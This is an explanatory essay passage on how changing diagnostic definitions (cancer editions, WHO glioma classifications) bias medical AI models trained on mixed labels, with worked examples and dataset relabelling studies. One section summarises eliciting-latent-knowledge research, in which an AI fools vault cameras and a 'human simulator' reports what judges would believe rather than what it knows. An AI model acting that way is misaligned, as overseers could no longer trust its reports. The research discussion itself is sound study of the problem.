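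That share depends on which editions the pathologists were using. If *e* stands for the edition and *x* for the image, then

P(label | *x*) = Σₑ P(*e* | *x*) × P(label | *x*, *e*)

The first factor is the chance that an image like this one got its label under edition *e*. The second is the chance that a pathologist using that edition would choose the label. Suppose pathologists call a lesion cancer 90% of the time under the old edition and 10% of the time under the new one, and 70% of the labels are old. The model's score will be

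0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Neither edition supports a score of 0.66. The score also looks just like ordinary doubt, because the model would give the same score if every label came from one edition and a third of pathologists disagreed with the rest. Testing the model on other slides from the same archive won't expose the problem, because about 66% of the lesions that score 0.66 will be labeled "cancer" and the model will seem well calibrated.

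If the team turns scores into yes-or-no answers with a cut-off of 0.5, the model will call this lesion cancer and appear to have learned the old edition. That answer only reflects the share of old slides in the training data. If the team adds newer slides until 40% of the labels are old, the score falls to 0.42 and the answer changes to "not cancer", although the tissue and both definitions are the same.

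*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of this result. It treats data collected over a period as a sample from the average of the distributions in that period. For very flexible yes-or-no classifiers trained with squared error, it proves that if the relation between inputs and labels changes, no single model can do well both before and after the change. A larger network or more slides from the same years would not help, unless the images show which period they come from.

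### When the image reveals its date

Images often do contain such clues. Suppose the hospital replaced its scanner at about the time it changed editions, so that scanner A made 90% of the old slides' images and 10% of the new ones. Out of every 100 slides:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Old edition | 63 | 7 |
| New edition | 3 | 27 |
| Chance that the label is old | 63/66 = 95.5% | 7/34 = 20.6% |
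| Score for the boundary lesion | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The same formula gives a score of 0.955 × 0.9 + 0.045 × 0.1 = 0.86 for scanner A and 0.206 × 0.9 + 0.794 × 0.1 = 0.26 for scanner B. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies the same lesion as cancer on scanner A and harmless on scanner B. Training that works correctly can produce this result, because the scanner helps to predict the label and a model that uses it gets a lower average penalty than one that ignores it.

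Pathology models pick up this kind of information easily. Many teams now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from many slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compares ten of these models. In nine, the 200 images that the model represented as most similar to a given image depended more on that image's medical centre than on its type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that researchers could identify the centre with 93–99% accuracy from all but one of the ten models, and that a later analysis of 20 models found none that was fully robust.

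Images can also carry traces of when they were taken. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes a set of thermal breast images in which every test image from 2012, and 13 of the 15 from 2013, came from a healthy person, while every image from 2015 onwards came from a patient. The year alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The trained models scored between 0.934 and 0.990, so the researchers could not rule out that the models had learned the period instead of the disease.

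Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether such clues affect the final diagnosis. They took slides from two centres at a time and built training sets in which the link between centre and diagnosis ranged from none to as strong as possible. The test slides had no such link. Across six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy generally fell as the link in the training set grew stronger, though two models lost little accuracy on one breast cancer dataset. ComBat, a standard method for removing differences between centres, lowered the team's combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 comparisons.

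Public archives can contain links as strong as the most extreme one in that experiment. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, which covers more than 140 institutions, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code alone identifies the type (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026)).

A perfect correction for the scanner would return the boundary lesion's score to 0.66 on both machines, but it would not settle which edition the model should follow.

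*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) tested a grading model on prostate samples collected between 1998 and 2015. Agreement with the reference grades, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily, stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 across five periods. This is good evidence that the age of the sample hardly affected the model's performance. It doesn't show which edition of the grading rules the model follows, because a model that applied the same blend of editions to samples from every period would also have stable agreement with reference grades made under one set of rules.

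### Concept drift

*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) distinguishes real concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and labels, P(*y* | *x*), changes while the inputs stay the same, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. A hospital can easily have both at once. A revised definition causes real drift, and so does a gradual change in pathologists' thresholds. PSA testing caused virtual drift when it brought in many more men with small prostate cancers.

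Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, use the term "definition-level shifts" for changes in what medical data mean. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its definition relied on signs of inflammation until a 2016 revision replaced these with signs of failing organs, so the label now applies to a different group of patients. Butler and colleagues warn that models can become "time-locked" to outdated standards.

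Hospitals that monitor a model often check whether recent inputs still resemble the training data. This check can detect a new scanner but not a revised diagnostic definition, because the revision doesn't change the images. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that standard tests for comparing two samples cannot directly test whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. To learn of a revision, a hospital needs newly labeled cases or the committee's announcement.

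*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) describes a system that updates a model after a change in definitions is announced. The system compares the old and new definitions, finds the stored records that the change could affect, relabels them and updates the model. For example, if a bank lowers its limit for suspicious payments from 5,000 to 3,000, only payments between those amounts can change category. On a benchmark of financial, demographic, cybersecurity and network data, the system reached 92.3% accuracy while reprocessing 14.7% of the records. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining.

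Most of those definitions were rules that a computer could apply, like a blast threshold for leukaemia. A pathologist would have to identify cribriform glands. Lamaakal's system sends cases that need judgement to people, so it saves less work when there are many such cases.

### Why clear cases can't settle the question

As in the bank example, a model's predictions can show which edition's category it has learned only in cases that the two editions classify differently.

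A test set of 1,000 slides might include 50 that show the boundary lesion from the earlier example. One model follows the old edition and calls all 50 cancer, while another follows the new edition and calls none cancer. Both are right about the other 950. Pathologists using the new edition would call five of the 50 cancer, so the first model scores 95.5% overall and the second 99.5%. Many teams would be pleased with either score, but on the boundary lesions alone the models score 10% and 90%.

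A random sample of routine cases may contain very few boundary lesions, so it is better to collect them deliberately. For a model that grades prostate biopsies, these are tumours with small cribriform glands, whose Gleason pattern changed in 2014. The team should also look at the model's scores, because 0.66 and 0.9 can give the same yes-or-no answer.

### Tests that can tell the categories apart

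The most informative test set has paired labels, meaning that pathologists have classified the same slides under both editions. For each lesion, the team can then work out how much weight *w* the model gives to the old edition:

score = *w* × (share calling it cancer under the old edition) + (1 − *w*) × (share under the new edition)

A score of 0.66 for the boundary lesion gives *w* = 0.7, which is the proportion of old labels in the training set. If *w* is near 0.7 for many different kinds of boundary lesion, the model has probably learned the blend. If it is near 0 for some kinds and near 1 for others, the model may be responding to a feature that neither edition uses, or to a clue about the date. Pathologists trained under the new edition may find it hard to apply the old one as their predecessors did, which is a weakness of this method. Labels made while the old edition was in use are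 better evidence of actual practice, where the archive has them.

Rescanning can show whether the model uses the scanner. The team puts the same glass slide through both machines and compares the scores. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) recommends paired rescans because they keep the tissue the same, whereas a comparison of two groups of patients mixes differences in equipment with differences in disease. For the boundary lesion, the possible results are:

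| What the model has learned | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| The old edition | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The new edition | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A blend, without using the scanner | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| A blend that depends on the scanner | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The team should rescan some clear cases as well. If their scores also change a lot, the new machine may produce images the model processes poorly. If only the boundary lesions' scores change, the model is probably using the scanner to infer the edition. Rescanning can't remove every clue to the date, though, since stains fade and laboratories change their reagents.

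Researchers can also examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between the image and the final score. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as the period or the scanner. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used probes to test whether a language model retains traces of when it learned something. They trained the model on six similar sets of facts, one after another. Probes could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including names the probes had not been trained on. After 30 more rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

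A pathology model trained first on old labels and then on new ones might retain similar traces of that order, although nobody has shown this. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the six sets from the start, the probes did no better than chance. Most teams shuffle their archives before training, so they should not expect such traces, and a probe would have to rely on clues in the images.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it for the diagnosis. Knowing whether the model represents both editions' answers for every slide would be more useful. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) sets out rival hypotheses about language models that answer differently depending on which character they are playing. On one hypothesis, the model always represents what each character would say, so a probe could recover the honest character's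 answer while the model is giving the other character's. On another, it represents only the current character. If the first were true of the pathology model, a probe might recover the new edition's diagnosis from an image made by scanner A.

### Experiments with conflicting labels

The mixture formula describes a perfectly trained model with unlimited data. Real models might be more accurate than the formula predicts if training favoured correct labels. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this idea on small language models, using maths problems that each appeared once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

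The largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59% of the time when the errors were random, but 49% when they all followed one false rule. No model of any size favoured the correct solution under that rule, though a different rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, was an exception. The result then depended on how common the false rule was. The model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

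An outdated edition resembles a consistent rule much more than random error, so these results suggest that training won't filter it out. However, maths problems are very different from tissue, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

Telling the model where each label came from seems more promising. In *That Label's Got Style*, Zepf, Petersen and colleagues (2023) studied models that outline objects in images. Annotators had used different tools, which produced different styles of outline, and training on the mixture biased the models. Giving the model each label's style during training reduced the bias and improved the outlines.

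The same approach would work for editions if the dataset records them. The model is then trained to estimate P(label | *x*, *e*) instead of the blend. For the boundary lesion, it gives 0.9 under the old edition and 0.1 under the new one. Neither score depends on the scanner, as long as the scanner adds no information about the label once the edition is known.

This still only predicts what pathologists would say under editions that already have labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a more ambitious method for language models. Developers tell the model during training how good its evaluator is, varying the evaluator's quality, and in use they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. The equivalent in pathology would be to ask for the diagnosis under a perfect edition that no committee has written. The labels don't determine that answer, so the method depends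 on the model extrapolating correctly from the editions it was trained on.

A team whose model accepts text could also describe the new definition in words, but the model may not follow it. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), models had to choose among options, each with a name and a definition. When the names contradicted the definitions, one model's accuracy was 13.6%, and removing the names raised it to 80.7%. A second model, which normally saw only the definitions, scored 85.1% when the researchers added names that matched them and 22.8% when the added names contradicted them. Revisions often keep the old name, as ISUP did with "pattern 3", so what a model has learned about the name could override the new definition. The contradictions in the experiment were extreme, though, and most revisions only move a boundary.

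A simpler change to training is to put conflicting examples in separate batches. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that language models made fewer errors on contradictory examples with this change. It may help if the examples differ in some way that the model can learn, but it can't help if two images are identical, because the best single score is still a blend of their labels.

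Discarding the old labels removes the conflict but leaves fewer examples. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) analyses a related trade-off in estimating the accuracy of labellers who change over time. Its upper limit on the error has one term that shrinks as more past data are included and another that grows with the amount of change during that time. The algorithm uses how often the labellers agree with one another to choose how far back to go. If every pathologist adopted a new edition on the same day, they might agree as often as before, and the algorithm would then discard nothing.

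### What the category could be

These tests can show how a model scores particular lesions. Someone has to decide what the model's category "cancer" is supposed to cover before calling any of those scores a mistake, and philosophers have long disagreed about what determines the meaning of such a word.

The simplest view is that the category records past usage, so the model's "cancer" means whatever the pathologists in the archive called cancer, weighted by how often they did so. This fits the mathematics, since 0.66 is the right summary of the labels. On this view, a revision makes the model out of date, like a dictionary from 1990, but not wrong about tumours.

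This view wrongly implies that the experts could not have been mistaken. The thyroid pathologists who created NIFTP concluded from patients' outcomes that the old name had given a false impression of the tumour, so they did not think they were just changing their vocabulary. A record of past usage also gives no guidance on a lesion that nobody has labelled before.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a different account of words for natural kinds. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, he considers whether "water" applied to the same liquid in 1750, before anyone knew its chemical composition, as in 1950. He thought it did, because someone who pointed to a glass and said "water" meant that liquid and anything else that was the same liquid. In his view, later chemists discovered what people had already been talking about.

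Putnam (1973) also argued that speakers depend on experts, an idea known as the division of linguistic labour. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet the two words referred to different trees when he used them, because other people knew the difference. A patient who says "melanoma" likewise relies on pathologists to pick out the disease. One objection is that the elm example shows only that people need experts to recognise elms, not that experts determine what "elm" means.

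If Putnam's account applies to cancer, the labels are imperfect attempts to pick out a biological kind, and a revision can correct them. The appendix tumours that the WHO now classifies as malignant are a plausible example, since pathologists learned that some of them spread. Grade Group 1 prostate disease fits the account much less well, because both sides in that dispute accept that it has the biology of cancer. If the WHO stops calling it cancer, it will have made a decision rather than discovered that the cells were something else.

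Putnam's account of "water" also assumes that most of what people call water is the same liquid. For cancer, it isn't obvious which similarity matters. The colon polyp counts as cancer if the test is invasion, but not if it is the ability to spread.

If a pathologist tells a patient that their tumour is no longer classed as melanoma, the patient will normally defer to the pathologist and stop calling it melanoma. A trained model will keep giving the same scores until somebody retrains it, unless its designers have built in a way to account for experts' revisions, for example by making the edition of the classification one of its inputs.

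Putnam's view is most likely to describe a model when experts make random mistakes about a real kind. Such mistakes mostly cancel out, so the model's yes-or-no answers could be more accurate than any single expert's.

According to a third group of views, past use does not settle every case. Friedrich Waismann, whom Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, observed that we define gold by contrast with certain other metals, but "there are always other directions in which the concept has not been defined". Waismann called this open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* explains that when a new case falls outside what has been defined, nothing has yet determined whether the word applies. The columnar cell lesions that British and Irish specialists could not agree on may be such cases. If so, a committee that later classifies them as atypical will be extending the definition, and neither side will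 have been wrong before then.

However, open texture doesn't describe every revision. Before 2016, it was settled practice among pathologists to call encapsulated thyroid tumours carcinoma, so the creation of NIFTP overturned an existing answer. It can also be hard to tell an open question from one whose answer is merely unknown, because disagreement among experts and a model's score of 0.5 look the same in both cases. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticises Waismann for not separating the two properly.

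Saul Kripke made a more radical argument in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and a sceptic asks what they should answer to 68 + 57. Their past answers fit both addition, which gives 125, and "quaddition", an invented rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The sceptic argues that nothing in the person's past answers or state of mind shows which rule they were following.

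Labels made up to 2025 are in the same position, because they fit both "cancer according to the fifth edition" and "cancer according to the fifth edition until the end of 2025, and the sixth edition after that" equally well. A trained model will give a definite score to any new slide, but that doesn't establish which rule it has learned. Kripke answered the similar point about people by distinguishing what someone will say from what they ought to say, since people can be disposed to make mistakes. Whether a model's score is correct likewise depends on a standard that somebody has to choose.

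No single view fits all the revisions. The reclassification of the appendix tumours looks like a discovery, renaming Grade Group 1 would be a choice, and there may never have been a correct category for the columnar cell lesions. A team that assumes its model has found the true biological category is therefore making a claim about particular tumours, and it would need evidence other than the labels to support it.

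### Reporting what is so or predicting what people will say

AI safety researchers have studied a closely related problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. Some of its plans might fool the cameras, so that the diamond seems safe after a thief has taken it. The AI predicts what its plans will do, so it may have predicted the theft. Its developers want to train it to answer questions truthfully, but they can only reward answers that human judges believe to be correct.

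Two different models could do well in this training. One, the direct translator, reports what the AI has inferred about the vault. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two give the same answers and receive the same rewards wherever the judges are right, but training favours the human simulator where the judges are wrong, because it reproduces their mistakes.

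A pathology model trained on diagnoses could learn either to classify the tumour itself or to predict what the pathologist would write. The two agree on clear cases. Where the pathologists' labels are wrong in a predictable way, for instance because the pathologists were strict or used an outdated edition of the classification, predicting the labels gives a lower training loss.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of these claims in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, then every model that performs as well as possible in all conditions is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. This holds for any method that rewards only behaviour and treats equally capable models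 alike. The second theorem is more hopeful than the first because it shows only that a simulator is possible, and it does not cover methods that examine the model's internals or somehow favour honest models over equally successful simulators.

The comparison with cancer works best when the question is whether a tumour will do harm, because that question, like the one about the diamond, has an answer even if nobody can see it at the time. The non-invasive thyroid tumours suggest a useful test. Before 2016, pathologists labelled them as carcinoma, and the patients did well after surgery. A model that predicts pathologists' labels would give those slides a high score for cancer, while one that estimates the danger would give them a low score.

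In the diamond problem, though, the AI already has the knowledge its developers want. A model trained only on slides and diagnoses may have no information about which tumours kill people, in which case its developers can't elicit it.

The comparison is weaker when the question is what to call a boundary lesion. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. They set aside ontology mismatch, where people and the AI divide up the world differently. "Is this polyp cancer?" may not refer to any single variable, since the fifth and sixth editions can give different answers about the same cells. An honest model could report how far the cells have spread and what each edition would call them, but it would have no further fact to report about which name is right.

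## Brain tumours: what happened to datasets and models when the definition changed

Gliomas are the most common group of primary brain tumours, which start in the brain rather than spreading there from another organ. The WHO changed how pathologists define gliomas in 2016 and again in 2021. For many older gliomas, researchers have both the original diagnosis and genetic test results, so they can relabel the tumours under the later definitions and count how many labels change.

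### One tumour, three names

Under the 2007 edition, pathologists named a glioma according to whether its cells looked like astrocytes, oligodendrocytes (both are supporting cells in the brain) or a mixture of the two. They graded it from II to IV based on how fast its cells were multiplying and whether it contained dead tissue or a dense growth of new blood vessels. A grade IV astrocytic tumour was a glioblastoma, the most common and most aggressive glioma. A mixed tumour was an oligoastrocytoma, a category on which pathologists often disagreed.

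The 2016 edition combined appearance with two genetic tests. One detects mutations in the genes *IDH1* and *IDH2*, and tumours without a mutation are called IDH-wildtype. The other checks whether the tumour has lost two pieces of chromosome, 1p and 19q, together. With these tests pathologists could sort nearly all oligoastrocytomas into astrocytomas and oligodendrogliomas, so the WHO strongly discouraged the mixed diagnosis. But a tumour's appearance could conflict with its genes. If it looked like an astrocytoma but had the genes of an oligodendroglioma, for example, the pathologist had to report both findings, as Leiria de Mendonça, Coletti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Updating TCGA glioma classification through integration of molecular data*.

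In the 2021 edition, the genes settle such conflicts. Most diffuse gliomas in adults now belong to one of three types:

- Oligodendroglioma has an *IDH* mutation and has lost both 1p and 19q.
- Astrocytoma has an *IDH* mutation but has not lost both pieces. It can be grade 2, 3 or 4.
- Glioblastoma has no *IDH* mutation and is always grade 4. It must also have dead tissue, new blood vessels or one of three genetic changes: a mutation in the *TERT* promoter, extra copies of the gene *EGFR*, or a gain of chromosome 7 with a loss of chromosome 10.

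Suppose a tumour removed in 2009 has cells that look like astrocytes, an area of dead tissue and an *IDH* mutation, but still has chromosome arms 1p and 19q. It is a "glioblastoma" under the 2007 edition, a "glioblastoma, IDH-mutant" under the 2016 edition and an "astrocytoma, IDH-mutant, grade 4" under the 2021 edition. The 2021 change separates patients with quite different prospects. In *Reclassification of TCGA Diffuse Glioma Profiles*, Zakharova, Efimov and colleagues (2022) found a median survival of 38.7 months for 43 patients with grade 4 IDH-mutant astrocytomas, compared with 14.0 months for patients whose tumours are still classified as glioblastomas.

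Other tumours moved into the glioblastoma category in 2021. A grade III astrocytoma with no dead tissue, no new vessels and no *IDH* mutation became a glioblastoma if it had a *TERT* promoter mutation. A pathologist could not make that diagnosis from the slide alone.

### Which edition public brain scans follow

*Exploring adult glioma through MRI* (Abbad Andaloussi, Maser and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 public MRI datasets, which together contain 62,019 images from 5,515 patients. Only two, UCSF-PDGM and ReMIND, follow the 2021 edition. Six or seven state which edition they used (the review gives both counts). For most of the others, Abbad Andaloussi and colleagues estimated the edition from publication dates, and they believe the majority follow the 2007 one. These estimates are uncertain because a dataset published in 2018 may contain tumours diagnosed ten years earlier.

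They infer that models trained on these datasets will diagnose by the 2007 standard. Their example is BraTS, a series of competitions whose dataset is one of the largest and most popular in the field. They write that a model trained on it would probably mistake grade 4 astrocytomas for glioblastomas, as would happen with the 45-year-old man's tumour.

This is a reasonable inference about any classifier whose labels all come from the 2007 edition, although the review did not test a model. If the labels come from several editions, the model will learn a blend of them. BraTS is also an awkward example because its competitions mainly ask for an outline of the tumour, which stays the same whatever the tumour is called. Researchers who use BraTS to predict grade have to rely on its low-grade and high-grade groups, and *Exploring Radiologic Criteria for Glioma Grade Classification on the BraTS Dataset*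 (2021) points out that this division does not match the WHO's. A classifier trained on those groups may not follow any edition.

Old labels can also spread to newer datasets. The 2021 version of BraTS includes 167 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Pathologists classified these patients' gliomas by appearance alone. Because the datasets overlap, a team that trained a model on BraTS and tested it on the Atlas could have tested it on some of the patients it was trained on.

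Many of these datasets lack the information needed to update their labels. In the Erasmus Glioma Database, 291 of 774 patients have neither an *IDH* nor a 1p/19q result. Another dataset records the loss of 1p and 19q but not the *IDH* status, so even a tumour that has lost both can't be confirmed as an oligodendroglioma.

The review states that 61% of the tumours in the Atlas's lower-grade collection were labelled oligoastrocytoma, which looks wrong. Leiria de Mendonça and colleagues count 130 among the collection's 515 patients, or 25%, and Zakharova and colleagues' counts also give 25%. The review covers only patients with MRI scans, so its percentage could differ somewhat, but 61% should not be used for the whole collection.

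### Relabelling The Cancer Genome Atlas

Much of the research on AI and glioma depends on the Atlas. *Applications of artificial intelligence in the analysis of histopathology images of gliomas* (2024) reviewed 83 studies and found that 52 used its slides. The tumours date from 1989 to 2013, and the Atlas still sorts them by their old diagnoses into two collections, glioblastomas and lower-grade gliomas (grades II and III). Because the project also analysed the tumours' genes, several groups have been able to relabel them under the 2021 edition.

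Zakharova and colleagues report that they updated 828 of 1,122 cases, meaning that they could assign a 2021 diagnosis to each of them. Many of these diagnoses did not change, since about half of the 828 are glioblastomas and most of those had been diagnosed as glioblastomas before. The group left out 75 cases with no recorded tumour type and could not classify another 219, mainly because genetic test results were missing.

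In *DNA damage response profile distinguishes poor-acting gliomas with shared methylome signatures*, Leelatian, Singh and colleagues (2025) report that two neuropathologists reviewed 792 cases and reclassified 282 lower-grade gliomas (53.3%) and 30 glioblastomas (11.4%). The lower-grade figure is high partly because the 2021 WHO classification has no oligoastrocytomas, so every one of them needed a new label. The change was much more serious for the 72 lower-grade tumours that became glioblastomas and the 37 that became grade 4 astrocytomas. Of the 30 reclassified glioblastomas, 19 (7% of all the glioblastomas) changed because tests had found an *IDH* mutation. The other 11 had no *IDH* result, so the neuropathologists replaced a definite diagnosis with "glioma, not otherwise specified".

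Leiria de Mendonça and colleagues used a script to classify 1,110 cases as astrocytoma, oligodendroglioma or glioblastoma. It could classify 959 under the 2021 rules (about 86%, though they report 87%). It could classify 1,094 under the 2016 rules, because a glioblastoma without an *IDH* result is still called a glioblastoma in that edition. Of the 947 cases classified under both editions, 134 (14%) changed type, including 33 that went from glioblastoma to astrocytoma, as the 45-year-old man's tumour did.

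*Impact of an evolving classification system on diffuse glioma repositories* (Satgunaseelan, Xian and colleagues, 2026) examines how many Atlas cases already have results for all the tests that the 2021 edition requires.

| Study | Cases considered | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zakharova and colleagues | 1,047 | Cases they could give a 2021 diagnosis | 828 (79%) |
| Leiria de Mendonça and colleagues | 1,110 | Cases they could give one of three names | 959 (86%) |
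| Satgunaseelan and colleagues | 1,047 | Cases that need no more tests | 876 (84%) |
| Leelatian and colleagues | 792 | Cases that changed category | 312 (39%) |

The first three results measure almost the same thing, and much of the difference between them comes from how strictly each group applied the rules. The full definition of glioblastoma also excludes tumours with mutations in the genes for histone H3, a protein that packages DNA. These mutations are typical of certain childhood gliomas. Zakharova and colleagues left 82 tumours unclassified because their H3 status was unknown, while Leiria de Mendonça and colleagues did not check H3.

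The stricter rule left 82 tumours unclassified, a large loss of data for the few errors it probably prevented. Among the 466 tumours without an *IDH* mutation whose H3 status was known, only three had an H3 mutation, all in patients aged 21 to 32. At that rate, the expected number of H3 mutations among the 82 unclassified tumours is less than one. A team that wants as many training examples as possible could reasonably include older patients whose H3 status is unknown, but doing the same in a study of young adults would be a poor choice.

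Satgunaseelan and colleagues criticise both earlier relabellings for ignoring the tumour's location in the brain, its H3 status and deletions of the genes *CDKN2A* and *CDKN2B*. These deletions make an *IDH*-mutant astrocytoma grade 4 whatever it looks like. The criticism is only partly fair, because Zakharova and colleagues list both H3 mutations and *CDKN2A/B* deletions among the data they used. Leiria de Mendonça and colleagues used neither, but they did not try to assign grades.

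Teams that build models often write their own versions of the diagnostic rules. *Joint Modelling Histology and Molecular Markers for Cancer Classification* (2025) computed labels for 1,054 cases from the Atlas and two other datasets, and called every tumour without an *IDH* mutation a glioblastoma, although the 2021 edition also requires dead tissue, new vessels or one of the three genetic changes. Cheng (2026), in *Clinically credible MRI radiogenomics in adult-type diffuse gliomas*, warns against this sort of substitution. A model that predicts a single mutation does not predict a WHO type unless its target includes the other conditions that define the type.

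After relabelling, the Atlas contains 305 glioblastomas according to Leelatian and colleagues, 352 according to *CARMIL* (2024), which describes a method for analysing slides, and 506 according to Leiria de Mendonça and colleagues. The counts differ partly because of these relabelling choices and partly because the studies started with different sets of patients, so "Atlas glioblastomas, WHO 2021" does not identify a particular set of training examples.

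### Old cases that need new tests

The Atlas is unusually easy to relabel because it has so much genetic data. Satgunaseelan and colleagues also examined the Sydney Brain Tumour Bank, which holds 707 tumour samples collected since 1993, and several international datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 37% and 100% of the cases diagnosed before the 2016 edition need more genetic tests for a full 2021 diagnosis.

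Rembrandt, a dataset of 444 cases from 2004 to 2006, records only what pathologists saw under the microscope, so all of its cases need more tests. In the Gravendeel dataset, published in 2009, just under two-thirds of the 278 cases need more tests. It has *IDH1* results for 80% of patients, but 1p/19q results for only 48% and no *IDH2* results.

The Sydney bank did better with its cases from 2007 to 2016, mainly because the hospital had used a cheap stain on 89% of those tumours. The stain detects the protein made by the most common *IDH1* mutation. Under the 2021 rules, a negative stain is enough to confirm a glioblastoma if the patient is at least 55, has never had a lower-grade glioma and has a tumour away from the midline of the brain. Younger patients need further tests because they are more likely to have a rarer *IDH* mutation that the stain misses. If the 45-year-old man had a rarer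 mutation of this kind, his tumour would look like a glioblastoma on both the slide and the stain.

Another 27 of the Sydney cases, or 11%, could be updated because the tumour came back and the hospital tested it the second time. This works only for patients who have a second operation. A recurrent tumour may also have acquired mutations that the first one lacked, so Satgunaseelan and colleagues advise caution, particularly with the markers used for grading.

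The necessary tests were repeatedly missing for patients under 55 with high-grade gliomas and for patients with *IDH*-mutant gliomas that looked like grade 2 or 3. A team that discards every case it can't relabel will therefore lose a disproportionate number of younger patients. The remaining labels would all follow the 2021 edition, but the model would have fewer examples of the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

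More testing can't classify every tumour. Five of the Sydney tumours diagnosed after 2021 did not fit any category even after extensive sequencing and an analysis of DNA methylation, the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off.

### Whether the 2021 grades are easier to predict

Moodi and colleagues (2023), in *Glioma Tumor Grading Using Radiomics on Conventional MRI*, tested how a change of edition affects a model's accuracy. The tumours of 237 patients had been graded under the 2007 edition, and a neuropathologist regraded them under the 2016 and 2021 editions. The team measured features of each patient's MRI scans, selected the most useful ones and trained 11 kinds of classifier to predict the grade. They used the same scans for each edition, so only the labels differed.

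The best classifier for the 2021 grades distinguished grades 2, 3 and 4 with an accuracy of 86% and an AUC of 0.92. These results were significantly better than those for the 2016 grades (P < 0.0001). When the classifiers only had to separate low-grade from high-grade tumours, they scored 1.00 on every measure.

One explanation is that the 2021 edition's categories are more natural. If tumours with the same mutations grow in similar ways, they may also look alike on a scan. Data from the Atlas give this explanation some support. Zakharova and colleagues used a computer to group tumours by gene activity and by DNA methylation, without using the diagnoses, and the groups matched the 2021 types better than the original ones. Survival differed significantly in 11 of 15 comparisons between the new categories (73%), against 12 of 21 between the old ones (57%). *Inferring Diagnostic and Prognostic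 Gene Expression Signatures Across WHO Glioma Classifications* also reports that gene activity fits the 2021 categories better than the 2016 ones.

Part of that agreement was expected, though. The Atlas helped to shape the 2021 edition, so it isn't an independent test of that edition. A definition based on genes should also match gene activity better than one based on appearance. The survival results are more persuasive but mixed, since grade 3 astrocytomas and grade 3 oligodendrogliomas still had indistinguishable survival. None of this evidence involves MRI, where a natural category could still be hard to see.

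Accuracy can also rise just because the sizes of the categories change. The 2021 edition moves some tumours from grades 2 and 3 to grade 4. In the Atlas, Leelatian and colleagues moved about a fifth of the lower-grade cases this way. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of grade 2 and grade 4 tumours but only half of grade 3 tumours, which are in the middle and easily confused with both. The numbers here are invented:

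| Grade | Share correct | Patients, 2016 | Correct | Patients, 2021 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 30 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 50% | 30 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 90% | 40 | 36 | 60 | 54 |
| All | | 100 | 78 | 100 | 82 |

Overall accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, although the classifier is no better at recognising any grade. A change in how many patients are in each category can't explain a higher AUC as easily, because AUC depends much less on those numbers. Comparing accuracy grade by grade would be more informative.

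The third possibility is leakage, meaning that the classifier had information in testing that it would not have with new patients. In the main analysis, Moodi and colleagues divided patients at random, so scans from the same hospital could be in both the training set and the test set. If one hospital contributed mostly grade 4 tumours, a classifier could do well by recognising that hospital's scanner. When the team kept the training and test hospitals separate, the classifiers still distinguished grade 2 from grade 4 well, but their scores were lower.

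Leakage would normally raise the scores for both editions, so it explains the high scores better than it explains the advantage of the 2021 grades. It could favour the 2021 grades if they happened to match the hospitals more closely. The very small P-value does not rule this out, and it probably overstates the evidence because the repeated tests all drew on the same 237 patients.

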